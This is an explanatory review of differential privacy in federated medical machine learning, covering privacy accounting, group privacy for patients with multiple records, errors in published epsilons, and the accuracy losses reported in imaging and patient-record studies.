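*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft use local differential privacy to collect usage data from devices. The classic example is randomised response, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose 312 of 10,000 patients have the sickle cell trait, and each patient reports the true answer 88% of the time, for an epsilon of 2. An analyst can correct for the false answers on average, but the estimated count still has a standard deviation of about 43 patients.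 For the same epsilon, a hospital that adds Gaussian noise to the true count needs a standard deviation of only 2, at a delta of 0.00001. The error in the local estimate also grows with the square root of the number of patients, whereas the noise the hospital adds to a single count stays the same.

Training has the same problem. If 1,000 patients each add noise with a standard deviation of σC to their own gradients, the noise in the sum is √1,000 × σC, or about 32σC. Hospitals that share the noise need only σC in total. Local noise must also be doubled, because it has to make any two possible gradients look alike, and two gradients of length C can be as far as 2C apart. Random sampling also loses its benefit if the server knows who sent each message.

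Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-first health research with federated learning*, treated each of 299 heart-failure patients as a separate client and trained a model to predict survival. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it. The AUC was 0.85 without added noise and 0.83 with either local or central noise. Central noise gave an epsilon of 0.165 at a delta of 0.00001. Local noise gave an epsilon of 1.36, but only for a single round, and simply adding it over 20 rounds would give 27. The model was a logistic regression with twelve inputs, so it had far fewer parameters to add noise to than an image network has.

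Local noise makes the most sense for data that a patient's phone or watch collects and no hospital has seen. For X-rays that a hospital took, local noise mostly protects patients from a party that already has the images. Some papers, including one by Heikkilä and colleagues, also use "local" for noise that an institution adds to protect its own records, so readers need to check whether the noise was added to one person's data or to a hospital's sum.

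### Images, patients and hospitals

If each patient has only one X-ray, as assumed so far, protecting an image is the same as protecting the patient. In real hospitals, the two often differ because a patient can have several X-rays. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) states that its guarantees limit the influence of each radiograph, not of each patient, and the study on representation geometry has the same limitation.

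If a patient has ten scans in a training set, and the privacy guarantee is an epsilon of 2 per scan with a delta of zero, the patient's own epsilon could be as high as 20, which is no useful protection. Removing one scan can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e², so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. This calculation, known as group privacy, gives an upper limit, and the real leak may be much smaller.

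A delta above zero makes the limit worse. Kato and colleagues give the general rule that an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes, for k records,

(kε, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ)

For ten scans with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.00001, the new delta is about 6,600. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a guarantee with a delta this large rules nothing out. A calculation specific to Gaussian noise is more meaningful. If all ten scans push a sum in the same direction, they can move it ten times as far as one scan, so μ rises from 0.5 to 5. An attacker's best balanced guess about whether the patient was included is then right up to 99.4% of the time, compared with 60% for a single scan.

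The chest X-ray model from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had an epsilon of 1.99 and a delta of 0.000006 for each image, but one patient could have as many as 124 images. The standard conversion gave an epsilon of 246.96 per patient and a delta with more than 100 digits. Kato and colleagues calculated that a typical DP-SGD run with an epsilon of 2.85 per record could have an epsilon of 2,100 for a person with 32 records. Part of that increase arises because the conversion overestimates the privacy loss. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) derives a tighter limit for DP-SGD, which gives the same group guarantee with much less noise than a standard conversion requires.

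A hospital can avoid the conversion by making the patient the unit of privacy. It samples patients instead of images, averages the gradients from all of a patient's scans and clips that average to length C. The resulting epsilon applies to each patient, however many scans they have. The drawback is that each step has fewer units, so more noise remains after averaging. If every patient had ten scans, a step with 100 patients would use 1,000 images, but the hospital would divide the noise by 100 instead of 1,000.

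Patients who visit several hospitals are harder to protect, because their epsilons add up and each hospital has only part of their records. Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use cryptography to find the patients they share, though this would reveal some information. Even noise that hides a hospital's entire dataset is not enough to protect these patients unless more is added, since one patient may affect every hospital's update.

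Kato and colleagues propose clipping each patient's contribution across the whole federation. Every hospital trains separately on each of its patients, clips the resulting update to a length of at most C and multiplies it by a weight. A patient's weights at all the hospitals add up to 1, so the patient's total contribution can't be longer than C either. They tested this on a heart disease dataset split across four sites and a cancer dataset split across six, with the records assigned to simulated patients. Clipping whole hospital updates gave a low epsilon but much worse predictions. Ordinary DP-SGD predicted fairly well but had a very large epsilon per patient. Clipping by patient gave competitive predictions with a small epsilon.

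Hospitals must match their patients' identities before they can use the method. The medical models had fewer than 100 parameters, and Kato and colleagues say it remains a challenge to scale their encrypted way of setting the weights up to models with millions of parameters.

An epsilon applies only to the data that went through the noisy procedure. Many medical models start from parameters that someone else trained, and the guarantee for the later training doesn't cover the records used to train those parameters. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues state that their guarantee also excludes the records they used for validation.

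The guarantee also does not cover new patients whose data someone feeds into the model. In one test by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, an attacker used the model to match anonymous X-rays to a separate collection of reports. The attacker could narrow the candidates by sex, age band and the angle of the X-ray. Among the 100 most confident matches in one dataset, 22% were correct with the original public model, 63% after further training without noise and 47% after further training with noise. These matches do not violate the guarantee because the images came from patients whose data was not used in the further training.

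### The four designs compared

The last column gives the noise in the averaged result, as a multiple of σC/1,000, for ten hospitals that each use 100 patients per step. All rows use the same σ. Matching epsilon across rows would require a larger σ where random sampling gives no benefit and a smaller σ where there are fewer releases.

| Design | Unit that epsilon protects | Whom patients must trust | Noise |
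|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD inside each hospital | One image, or one patient if the hospital clips by patient | Their own hospital | 3.2 |
| Noise at the server | One hospital | Their own hospital and the server | 100 |
| Shared noise with secure aggregation | One image, or one patient if the hospitals clip by patient | Their own hospital, and enough other hospitals not to collude | 1 |
| Local noise on each contribution | One person's contribution | Only their own device | At least 32 |

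## How is a budget of 2 spent over a training run?

Every noisy training step reveals a little about the patients, so an epsilon of 2 for the whole run leaves very little for each step. A privacy accountant is a method for calculating the total epsilon at a given delta from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Better accountants let a hospital prove the same guarantee with far less noise.

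Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients with one X-ray each and trains a model with DP-SGD. Each patient has a 2% chance of being included at each step, so the expected batch size is 200. The hospital trains for 1,000 steps, or 20 passes through the data, and wants an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 0.00001 for the whole run.

### Basic and advanced composition

Basic composition adds up the epsilons and deltas of all the steps, so each of the 1,000 steps can have an epsilon of only 0.002 and a delta of 0.00000001. If the hospital also assumes that a patient could be in every batch, the exact condition for Gaussian noise requires a noise multiplier of about 1,900. The noise in each coordinate then has a standard deviation of about 1,900C, where C is the clipping norm. The sum of 200 clipped gradients can't be longer than 200C, so the model would learn almost nothing.

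Basic composition is wasteful because it assumes that every step leaks as much as it can, always in the same direction. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much likelier that output is with the patient's record than without it. Over a long run, some steps make the patient's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition takes advantage of this. As Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) state it in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, k steps that each have the same ε and δ have a total delta of kδ + δ′ and a total epsilon of

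ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + kε × (e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is a small extra allowance that the hospital chooses. When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the hospital reserves half its delta for δ′, each step can have an epsilon of about 0.012, six times as much as before, and the noise multiplier falls to about 360.

Even this formula discards information, because it uses only one pair of epsilon and delta for each step. The parameter μ covers all the pairs at once, and it has a simple exact rule. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the total for several Gaussian releases as

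μ_total = √(μ_1² + μ_2² + … + μ_T²)

One step with noise multiplier σ has a μ of 1/σ, so 1,000 steps have a μ of √1,000/σ. An epsilon of 2 at this delta corresponds to a μ of 0.5, which requires a noise multiplier of 63 over 1,000 steps.

### Amplification by sampling

The remaining reduction comes from choosing patients at random. Suppose a step would have an epsilon of 1 for a patient who was certain to be in the batch. If the patient instead has a 2% chance of being included, the step doesn't use their record 98% of the time. The record can therefore make an output at most 0.98 + 0.02 × e = 1.034 times as likely, which gives an epsilon of 0.034. This holds as long as the choice of patients stays secret.

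With a sampling rate of 2%, the noise multiplier in the example falls from 63 to about 1.4. The gain is mostly in computing time, because the noise in the average gradient stays nearly the same. Its standard deviation would be 0.0063C if the hospital used all 10,000 patients at every step with a multiplier of 63, and 0.0072C with batches of 200 and a multiplier of 1.4. With the smaller batches, the hospital calculates only one fiftieth as many gradients.

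### Rényi and privacy-loss-distribution accountants

Sampling makes the privacy loss of a step harder to calculate, because the output now comes from a mixture of two cases. Abadi and colleagues solved this with the moments accountant, which later became part of a broader framework called Rényi differential privacy. It summarises the privacy loss by averages of its powers. Let P be the probability of an output with the patient's record and Q its probability without it. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

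D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[(P/Q)^α]

where E is the average over outputs produced without the record. These divergences simply add up from step to step. A Gaussian step without sampling contributes α/(2σ²), and a sampled step contributes less. The accountant adds the contributions and converts the total:

ε = D_total + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

It repeats this for many values of α and reports the lowest epsilon. The result is always a valid upper limit, but it is usually too high because a few averages don't fully describe how the privacy loss varies. The calculation takes no longer for a million steps than for ten.

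A privacy-loss-distribution accountant tracks the whole distribution of the loss instead. The total loss is the sum of a random loss from each step, so the accountant can combine the steps' distributions in the same way as one finds the distribution of the total of several dice. If Y is the total loss for an output produced with the patient's record, delta is the average of 1 − e^(ε − Y) over all outputs, counting zero whenever Y is below ε. Gopi and colleagues made this calculation fast for long runs and computed upper and lower limits that almost coincide. They note that cutting the calculated epsilon from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many passes through the data within the same budget.

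A third approach approximates the whole run as a single Gaussian release with one value of μ, and the approximation becomes more accurate as the number of steps grows. Its formula is simple enough to work out on a calculator, but Gopi and colleagues warn that it can significantly understate epsilon. Bu and colleagues calculated an epsilon of 2.32 from this approximation and 3.01 from the moments accountant for the same run, which made 60 passes over images of handwritten digits with a noise multiplier of 1.1 and a delta of 0.00001.

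Libraries such as Opacus and JAX-Privacy include both Rényi accountants and more exact ones. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, studied training with fixed-size batches, where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. In many of these settings, but not all, an improved Rényi accountant gave a lower epsilon than the more exact kind.

These accountants assume an attacker sees the result of every step. Someone who sees only the finished model may learn less, and Bok cites several attempts to prove this, but they depend on restrictive assumptions, such as a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks don't have. In a federation, the server or the other hospitals also see intermediate models.

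### A large hospital and a small one

The Gaussian approximation for DP-SGD is

μ = q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where q is the sampling rate and T is the number of steps. The table solves it for σ, with μ set to 0.5. It compares the hospital with 10,000 patients to one with 1,000, which uses the same expected batch of 200 and also makes 20 passes through its data.

| Quantity | 10,000 patients | 1,000 patients |
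|---|---|---|
| q | 200 / 10,000 = 0.02 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 |
| T | 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 | 20 / 0.2 = 100 |
| q × √T | 0.632 | 2 |
| √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) | 0.5 / 0.632 = 0.791 | 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 |
| e^(1/σ²) | 1 + 0.791² = 1.625 | 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625 |
| 1/σ² | 0.486 | 0.0606 |
| σ | 1.4 | 4.1 |

The small hospital needs almost three times as much noise, even though it takes a tenth as many steps. Each of its patients is ten times as likely to be in a given batch, so random sampling protects them less. A smaller batch wouldn't help. With batches of 20, the small hospital would have a sampling rate of 2% and could use a noise multiplier of 1.4 for 1,000 steps, but the noise would be divided by 20 instead of 200. The noise in its average gradient would be 0.072C, compared with 0.020C for batches of 200 and 0.007C at the large hospital.

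These multipliers are approximations, and neither run meets the rule of thumb from Gomez and colleagues, which is a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. A Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of about 2.3 for both runs. To prove an epsilon of 2 with that accountant, the large hospital would need a multiplier of about 1.6. A hospital should use the formula for planning and a proper accountant for the figure it publishes.

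Published medical results show the same effect of size. Das, Banerjee and Mohanty (2026), in *iGRAIL*, trained models for three simulated hospitals on several datasets, with a noise multiplier of 1.35 and a delta of 0.000001. Epsilon was 3.6 for a diabetes dataset of 100,000 records but 34.3 for a cancer dataset of 569. Training lasted 20 rounds of two passes each. With a batch size of 128, a client with few records would put all of them into every batch, so random sampling would give its patients no extra protection. A Rényi accountant gives exactly 34.3 for 40 such steps.

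Splitting a dataset among more clients similarly uses more of the privacy budget if each client protects its own patients. In *Federated Learning Architecture*, Karatas, Ertug and colleagues (2026) used a noise multiplier of 5 on records from 768 women tested for diabetes. After ten rounds, epsilon was 1.27 with three clients and 2.42 with ten. With ten clients, epsilon was 0.71 after the first round, so ten times as much training multiplied it by only 3.4, close to the square root of ten.

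Small hospitals can partly offset this disadvantage by sharing noise under secure aggregation. Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each could draw a combined batch of about 200 from all 10,000 patients. A total noise multiplier of 1.4 would then be enough for 1,000 steps, just as for one large hospital.

### Patients at several hospitals

Hospitals don't have to add their budgets if no patient appears at more than one of them. If ten such hospitals each train with an epsilon of 2, each patient's epsilon is still 2, because the other nine hospitals never use that patient's record. Their updates can depend on the record only through the shared model, which already has noise in it, so by the post-processing property they don't increase the patient's epsilon.

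For a patient with records at two hospitals, basic composition gives a total epsilon of 4 at a delta of 0.00002. If each hospital adds its own Gaussian noise and has a μ of 0.5, the combined μ is

√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

which corresponds to an epsilon of about 2.9 at a delta of 0.00001. The total is higher if the hospitals share noise under secure aggregation, because both records then go into the same noisy sum. The patient is about twice as likely to affect a given step, so μ roughly doubles to 1, and epsilon rises to about 4.4.

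A federation may not know how many of its patients have records at more than one site. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has at most one record across all sites. This assumption may be reasonable for hospitals in different countries, but not for a cancer centre and the general hospital that refers patients to it.

### Retraining and tuning

Training again on the same records also spends more of the budget. If the large hospital repeats its run once and releases both models, every patient has a μ of 0.71 and an epsilon of 2.9, as with two hospitals. After five yearly runs, patients whose records were in all of them have an epsilon of about 5. Deleting the old models doesn't lower epsilon if someone has already seen them.

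Before the final run, engineers usually try several learning rates, clipping norms or network sizes. If they make ten trial runs on patient records, each with a μ of 0.5, and treat all the results as released, the total μ is 1.58 and epsilon is about 7.5. To keep total epsilon at 2, each run would need a μ of 0.16. By the same formula, the noise multiplier would have to rise from 1.4 to 4.1, so tuning adds as much noise for the large hospital as having only 1,000 patients would. Tuning without noise is worse, because no epsilon then limits how much the chosen settings depend on the records. Tuning on public images avoids both problems.

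A hospital can track its cumulative privacy loss with a privacy odometer. *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) describes one that adds up the squares of μ. With a μ budget of 0.5, the squares can total at most 0.25. If a first model uses a μ of 0.3, its square is 0.09, which leaves 0.16 for later models, equivalent to a μ of 0.4.

### Common errors in published epsilons

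Some papers report an epsilon that covers only one round. Nasir, Rehmat and colleagues (2026), in *FFT-GA-BC*, recommend an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.00001 for a federated system that classifies genetic variants. They calculate a noise level of about 3.76, which is correct for a single release, but the system trains for 50 rounds. In their discussion, they put the total epsilon at up to 15.04, using a Rényi order of 2. An order of about 3.6 would lower this to 10.8, and the exact rule for Gaussian noise gives 9.3. An epsilon of 1 for all 50 rounds would require about seven times as much noise.

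The same paper leaves the unit of privacy unclear. Nasir and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in one record, but they clip each client's whole update to a length of 1. Changing one record could reverse the direction of a clipped update, moving it a distance of 2. Their noise level fits a distance of only 1, so even the figure for a single round holds only if neighbouring datasets differ by an entire client or the noise is doubled.

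Preparing the data can also mean that a row no longer corresponds to one patient. Karatas and colleagues balanced their diabetes data with SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending the records of similar real ones. One woman's record could shape several rows of the training data. The epsilon of 2.42 applies to single rows, so it doesn't limit what the model reveals about her. The researchers also filled in missing values with medians calculated from the patients' data, without adding noise.

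A system may also contain more than one trained model. The *iGRAIL* system first trains a generator of artificial patient records and then a classifier, and both learn from real patients. The 40 steps that explain the epsilon of 34.3 match the classifier's schedule, whereas the generator trained for three rounds of one pass each, so the published figure appears to leave out the generator. Das and colleagues state in their abstract that stronger noise reduced epsilon by 72.5% for the cancer data. The reduction was from 124.9 to 34.3, and at 34.3 the worst-case factor is still nearly 800 trillion. Later in the paper, they caution that this value doesn't mean the leakage is negligible.

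The hardest error to notice is in how the software picks its batches. The usual privacy accountants assume Poisson sampling, which picks each patient independently, but most training software shuffles the records, cuts the list into batches and uses each record exactly once per pass. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers commonly train with shuffling but report the epsilon for Poisson sampling, and that the epsilons for the two methods can differ substantially. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result from one pass to many and offered a way to run Poisson sampling on large datasets.

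If the large hospital shuffled its records, a simple calculation would still give a valid upper limit on epsilon. Each patient would be in exactly one batch per pass, so 20 passes would make 20 Gaussian releases. With a noise multiplier of 1.4, μ is √20/1.4, or about 3.2, and the limit on epsilon is about 18. The true epsilon for a secret random order may be much lower, but the hospital couldn't use the Poisson formula to claim an epsilon of 2. To prove an epsilon of 2 with the simple calculation, it would need a noise multiplier of 8.9.

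The two methods are hard to compare because removing a record from a shuffled list also moves other records into different batches. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) therefore replaces the record with a blank one that has no effect on training. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses the same approach for a single pass and proves that both methods have the same worst-case limit, up to a constant factor. If the noise multiplier is too low, neither method can keep the best attacker close to random guessing.

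To recalculate a published epsilon, a reader needs the delta, the unit of privacy, the noise multiplier, the sampling method and rate, the total number of steps, and the privacy accountant used.

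## How much accuracy do federated medical models lose?

At an epsilon between 1 and 4, medical models have lost between almost nothing and more than 30 percentage points of accuracy or AUC. The loss depends on the task, the number of patients, the type of network and how researchers measure performance. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. Of the 29 studies in its table of DP-SGD models, only nine used federated training. The other 20 trained on data in one place, so they measure the loss from noise without the added difficulty of training across hospitals whose patients differ.

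At an epsilon of about 5 to 10, most models in the review scored close to their results without noise, but at an epsilon near 1 many scored well below them. Eleven comparisons in the review give an accuracy or AUC without noise, at an epsilon of 1 to 3, and at an epsilon of 8 to 10. Counting 0.01 of AUC as one point, the median loss was 8 points at an epsilon of 1 to 3 and 2 points at 8 to 10. Losses varied widely between models. One model for tabular data fell from an AUC of 0.98 without noise to 0.92 at an epsilon of 10 and 0.70 at an epsilon of 1. A model for graphs derived from medical images fell only from 0.985 to 0.951 at an epsilon of 1.

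Three of the studies used an epsilon of exactly 2. A chest X-ray model by Yan and colleagues fell from an AUC of 0.99 to 0.965, and one by Odeyomi and colleagues fell from 92% accuracy to 88%. A time-series model by Gong and colleagues fell much further, from 88.5% to 75.3%.

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that many papers don't report the number of training passes, the noise multiplier or delta. Few federated studies test more than one epsilon, so the evidence on federated models near an epsilon of 2 comes from only a few experiments.

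### Medical images

Adnan, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis*, trained a model to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that records which institution supplied each one. Four institutions acted as clients, with 705 training slides in total, and slides from three others were used as an external test. The privacy guarantee applied to individual slides, with an epsilon of 2.90 at a delta of 0.0001.

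On test slides from the four institutions, the federated model was 82.3% accurate both with and without noise. On slides from the three outside institutions, noise lowered its accuracy from 74.1% to 70.7%. Models that each institution trained alone reached only 65% to 71% on their own test slides and 56% to 70% on the outside slides. An institution that joined would therefore have gained more accuracy from the other institutions' slides than it lost to the noise.

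These results are imprecise because the test set had only about 180 slides from the four institutions, so chance alone can easily move accuracy by three points. When Adnan and colleagues varied the settings, accuracy on those slides was 83.2% at an epsilon of 2.34 but 78.2% at an epsilon of 10. A higher epsilon means less noise, which should not make a model worse, so chance or poorly matched settings probably explain the difference.

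The epsilon of 2.90 also assumes that each batch of 32 was drawn from the pooled set of 705 slides. If each institution instead drew batches of 32 from its own slides, a Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of about 6 to 7 for the same training.

Dividing data among many clients can lower accuracy more than noise does. In a separate test without noise, Adnan and colleagues trained on 1,806 slides. Accuracy was 84.8% when they pooled the slides, 82.4% when they split them evenly among four clients and 64.1% when they split them among 32.

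In chest X-ray classification, the accuracy loss depends on the choice of network. Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, divided two public collections, one of adults and one of children, among 36 simulated clients. The task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. Each client ran DP-SGD on its own images, with one image as the unit of privacy. Delta was slightly below one divided by the client's number of images, with a ceiling of 0.01 for very small clients. The table below gives the average AUC for two widely used image networks.

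| Epsilon | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

Without noise, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 performed equally well. At an epsilon of 3, DenseNet121 lost 8 points and ResNet50 lost 23. A hospital that picks a network by its performance without noise could therefore choose badly. ResNet50 has more than three times as many trainable parameters as DenseNet121, and DP-SGD adds noise to each one, which may explain part of the difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the dense connections between DenseNet121's layers may also help.

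The averages give every client equal weight, although seven clients had only three test images each. If two of those images are normal and one is abnormal, the AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, apart from ties. AUCs are steadier for the five clients with large collections. With DenseNet121, their AUC fell by an average of 0.03 at an epsilon of 6 or 10 and by 0.06 at an epsilon of 3. Some of this loss may come from shorter training, because Ziegler and colleagues allowed 20 rounds without noise but only 10 with it.

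Easier tasks and looser privacy budgets produce much smaller losses. Haj Fares and Saad (2024), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Medical Imaging*, classified small images of blood cells from BloodMNIST, one of the MedMNIST datasets. They combined differential privacy, at an epsilon of 6 and a delta of 0.00019, with secure aggregation. With 10 simulated clients, accuracy was 98.76% with neither technique, 98.11% with secure aggregation alone and 97.78% with both. With 20 clients, the figures were 97.77%, 97.01% and 96.89%.

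Secure aggregation should give the server the same sum as before, apart from rounding, so the drop of 0.65 points for ten clients probably reflects rounding or ordinary variation between training runs. Adding the privacy noise lowered accuracy by another 0.33 points, too little to distinguish from such variation. The accuracy of PriMIA, an older system that Haj Fares and Saad list for comparison, fell from 90% to 85% on the same dataset with both techniques.

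Losses were far larger in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026), which divided 15,847 images among eight simulated clients. Without noise, the best federated models were 98.52% accurate at separating normal from abnormal images and 89.53% accurate at sorting images into normal, benign and malignant. With a noise multiplier of 2, accuracy on the first task stayed above 82%, but no model exceeded 68.42% on the diagnostic tasks.

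The epsilon that corresponds to these losses is unclear. The abstract gives a value below 1, but the main text gives about 30,250 by basic composition and about 270 by a tighter estimate. The method as described adds to the average gradient of a batch the amount of noise that DP-SGD normally adds to the sum. If the software did the same, the noise was larger than usual by a factor equal to the batch size. The true epsilon could then be below 1, and the heavy noise would explain the poor accuracy.

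*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy drops markedly and training becomes unstable when institutions add a fixed amount of noise under a tight privacy budget. Adjusting the noise during training and for each parameter recovered 5 to 7 points of accuracy.

### Patient records and rare outcomes

Models for patient records often have far fewer parameters than image networks, and some tolerate a lot of noise. The twelve-input heart-failure model by Sadilek and colleagues lost only 2 points of AUC at an epsilon of 0.165. This is a counterexample to the statement in *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) that an epsilon below 1 typically leaves complex risk models no better than guessing, though that statement is about much more complex models.

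The original heart-failure study, which pooled the data and added no noise, reported an AUC of 0.82, slightly below the noisy federated model's 0.83. Sadilek and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The fall in AUC from 0.85 without noise to 0.83 with it is the fair measure of the noise's effect, because both of those models had the same regularisation.

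Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, studied the harder problem of predicting which patients would die in hospital. The data came from 466,351 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of US hospital records, with five care units as clients. Tertulino used FedProx, a version of federated averaging that discourages each client's model from moving too far from the shared one. Each client ran DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 1.5.

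At a delta of 0.00001, epsilon was 1.19 for the emergency department, which had 80% of the admissions, and 3.64 for the discharge lounge. For the three smallest clients, it ranged from 8.75 to 9.12. These values apply to single rows of training data. Many patients had several admissions, and Tertulino also added artificial rows with SMOTE, so the values don't limit what the model reveals about a patient.

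The results depend heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| AUC-PR | 0.255 | 0.215 |
| F1 | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Precision | 0.221 | 0.139 |
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.674 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Training time | 486 seconds | 2,012 seconds |

Recall is the share of dying patients whom the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. F1 combines them:

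F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, so it summarises precision across all possible thresholds for flagging a patient.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because only about 2% of the patients died. A program that predicted survival for everyone would be 98% accurate, better than either model, but would never identify a patient at risk. Among 10,000 admissions, about 198 patients die. The model without noise flags 397 patients, of whom 88 die. The model with noise flags 960, of whom 133 die, so it finds 45 more of the dying patients but raises more than 500 extra false alarms.

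The added alarms may be acceptable if each one leads to a quick extra check by a nurse, but not if each flagged patient needs a scarce intensive-care bed. Some of the change also comes from the thresholds, which Tertulino set separately for each model to get the best F1 on a validation set. A hospital could compare the models more fairly by fixing the number of alarms at what its staff can handle and counting how many dying patients each model finds.

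AUC barely changed because it measures false alarms against the very large number of survivors, so the extra alarms raise the false-positive rate only from about 3% to 8%. AUC also includes performance at much higher false-positive rates, which no hospital would accept. AUC-PR, which is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare, fell by 16%. However, AUC-PR values from datasets with different death rates are not comparable, because the score depends on how common the outcome is. A random ranking would score about 0.02 on these patients and 0.5 if half of them died.

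Doctors may also use the predicted probability, for instance to decide how closely to watch a patient with a 20% risk of death. The model then needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually die. Tertulino suggests that clipping and noise disturbed the predicted probabilities more than the model's ranking of patients. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues includes a survival model by Fan and colleagues with a similar problem. The model's integrated Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, rose from 17 to 21 at an epsilon of 1 and to 18 at an epsilon of 8.

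Noise can also affect one class more than the other, which a single overall score would not show. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a model for detecting high blood pressure had a lower F1 for people with and without the condition as epsilon fell, but the drop was larger for those without it.

The mortality model's 16% drop in AUC-PR is uncertain because Tertulino trained the noisy model with only one random seed. Over five seeds, the model without noise averaged an AUC-PR of 0.230, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The noiseless model used in the comparison scored higher, at 0.255, and the noisy model's 0.215 is within one standard deviation of the average. The drop caused by the noise could therefore be smaller than 16%.

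Keeping the data separate may have reduced accuracy more than adding noise did. A model trained on pooled records without noise had an average AUC-PR of 0.312, compared with 0.230 for the federated one. This difference of 0.08 is twice the drop after noise was added. Studies that compare only two federated models do not measure this loss.

The increase in training time is clearer. Training took 4.1 times as long, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record.

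### A reported gain at epsilon 1.9

Some papers report that a model improved after noise was added. Himanshu and Singh (2025), in *Federated Learning-Based Decentralized Encryption Key Generation with Enhanced Cloud Privacy Protections*, predicted hospital deaths from a small part of MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database Tertulino used. They report an accuracy of 94.8% with federated learning alone and 96.1% with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1.9.

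Regularisation could in principle explain such a gain, because clipping and noise make it harder for a model to memorise individual patients, which can help it with new ones. Mohammadi and colleagues offer this explanation for earlier chest X-ray research by Tayebi Arasteh's group, in which performance on data from other institutions hardly changed at epsilons from about 1 to 10. But in Himanshu and Singh's noise test, accuracy fell from 95.2% at a noise multiplier of 0.5 to 90.1% at a multiplier of 2. They list a multiplier of 1 in their main settings, yet the accuracy they report for the private model is higher than both of those figures.

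Besides the added noise, the private model used an optimiser that clips gradients, while the other model used ordinary gradient descent. Clipping alone can steady training when a few patients have unusual values. To isolate the effect of noise, researchers would need to train a third model with clipping but no noise, and to tune all three equally well.

Chance is another plausible explanation for the reported gain. The data files contain 129 admissions from 100 patients, and 1.3% of 129 is fewer than two admissions. Even if every admission had been in the test set, the gain could come from one or two patients.

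The epsilon is doubtful too. The paper's settings table lists it only as "Estimated" and gives no delta. If five clients shared 129 admissions equally, each would have about 26, fewer than the batch size of 32, so random sampling would add no protection. With a noise multiplier of 1, a single step has an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of 0.00001, and five steps have about 11.5.

Other results in the paper conflict with the reported gain. A summary chart shows an accuracy of about 0.80 for the private system, 0.82 for federated learning alone and 0.85 for training on pooled data, which is the order one would expect if federation and noise both reduce accuracy.

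*Federated learning with differential privacy for breast cancer diagnosis* (Shukla, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported the same figures, 96.1% accuracy at an epsilon of 1.9, for the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset. Himanshu and Singh cite that result and describe their own as equal to it, but they don't explain why a different disease and dataset would produce the same numbers.

Shukla and colleagues compared their private federated model with an ordinary model, trained on pooled data, that was 96.0% accurate. The dataset has 569 patients, so the 0.1-point difference between the models is less than one patient, which suggests that they performed about equally well. The difference can't show that noise helped, because the models also differ in how their data are stored. On a cancer dataset of the same size, Das and colleagues had an epsilon of 34.3 with a noise multiplier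 of 1.35, so reaching an epsilon of 1.9 would require far more noise or much less training.

Neither paper gives good reason to expect noise to improve a medical model. A convincing study would train models with and without noise, repeat each with many random seeds, use the same clipping and regularisation for both, and report a complete privacy calculation.

### Losses by study and task

This table compares the main federated experiments. For Ziegler and colleagues it shows DenseNet121, and for Haj Fares and Saad it shows ten clients.

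| Study | Data and clients | Unit of privacy | Epsilon (delta) | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
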